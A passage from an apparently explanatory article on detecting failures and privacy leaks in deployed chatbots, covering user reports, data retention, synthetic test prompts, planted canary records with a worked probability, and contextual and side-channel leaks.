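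A button for reporting a bad answer lets users decide whether to share it, but they will report only the errors they notice. A company can also delete conversations after a set time. If it deletes them after 30 days, it loses the records from the start of a failure like the longest in Wu's study, which raised no alarm for 60 days. Test prompts that the company writes itself contain no private data, so engineers can store and replay them indefinitely. This is another advantage of continuous production tests, although such prompts won't reproduce a fault that depends on one customer's unusual file.

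### Why leaks need different detectors

An answer can leak information and still be completely accurate. If a chatbot shows one customer another's order history, accuracy tests will find nothing wrong, and a grader can't determine from the answer alone whose orders they are. Detecting the leak requires checking who owns the data and who is receiving it, as with the ownership checks that OpenAI added after its 2023 fault.

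Planted records can reveal mix-ups that other checks miss. The company creates test accounts containing long random strings and has a program search other users' answers for them. One match is practically proof of a leak, because such a string would not appear by chance. If 0.1 percent of accounts are planted and a bug sends data from 1,000 randomly chosen accounts to the wrong people, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The program can check each answer without storing it or showing it to staff, so this method intrudes less on privacy than reading conversations.

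Planted strings won't reveal that an assistant told a manager about a medical appointment, because the data belong to the user who asked for the message. To catch that leak, a detector has to judge whether the information suits the recipient. Planted strings also can't reveal a side channel such as packet sizes, which the provider has to look for by measuring its own traffic from outside, as an attacker would.
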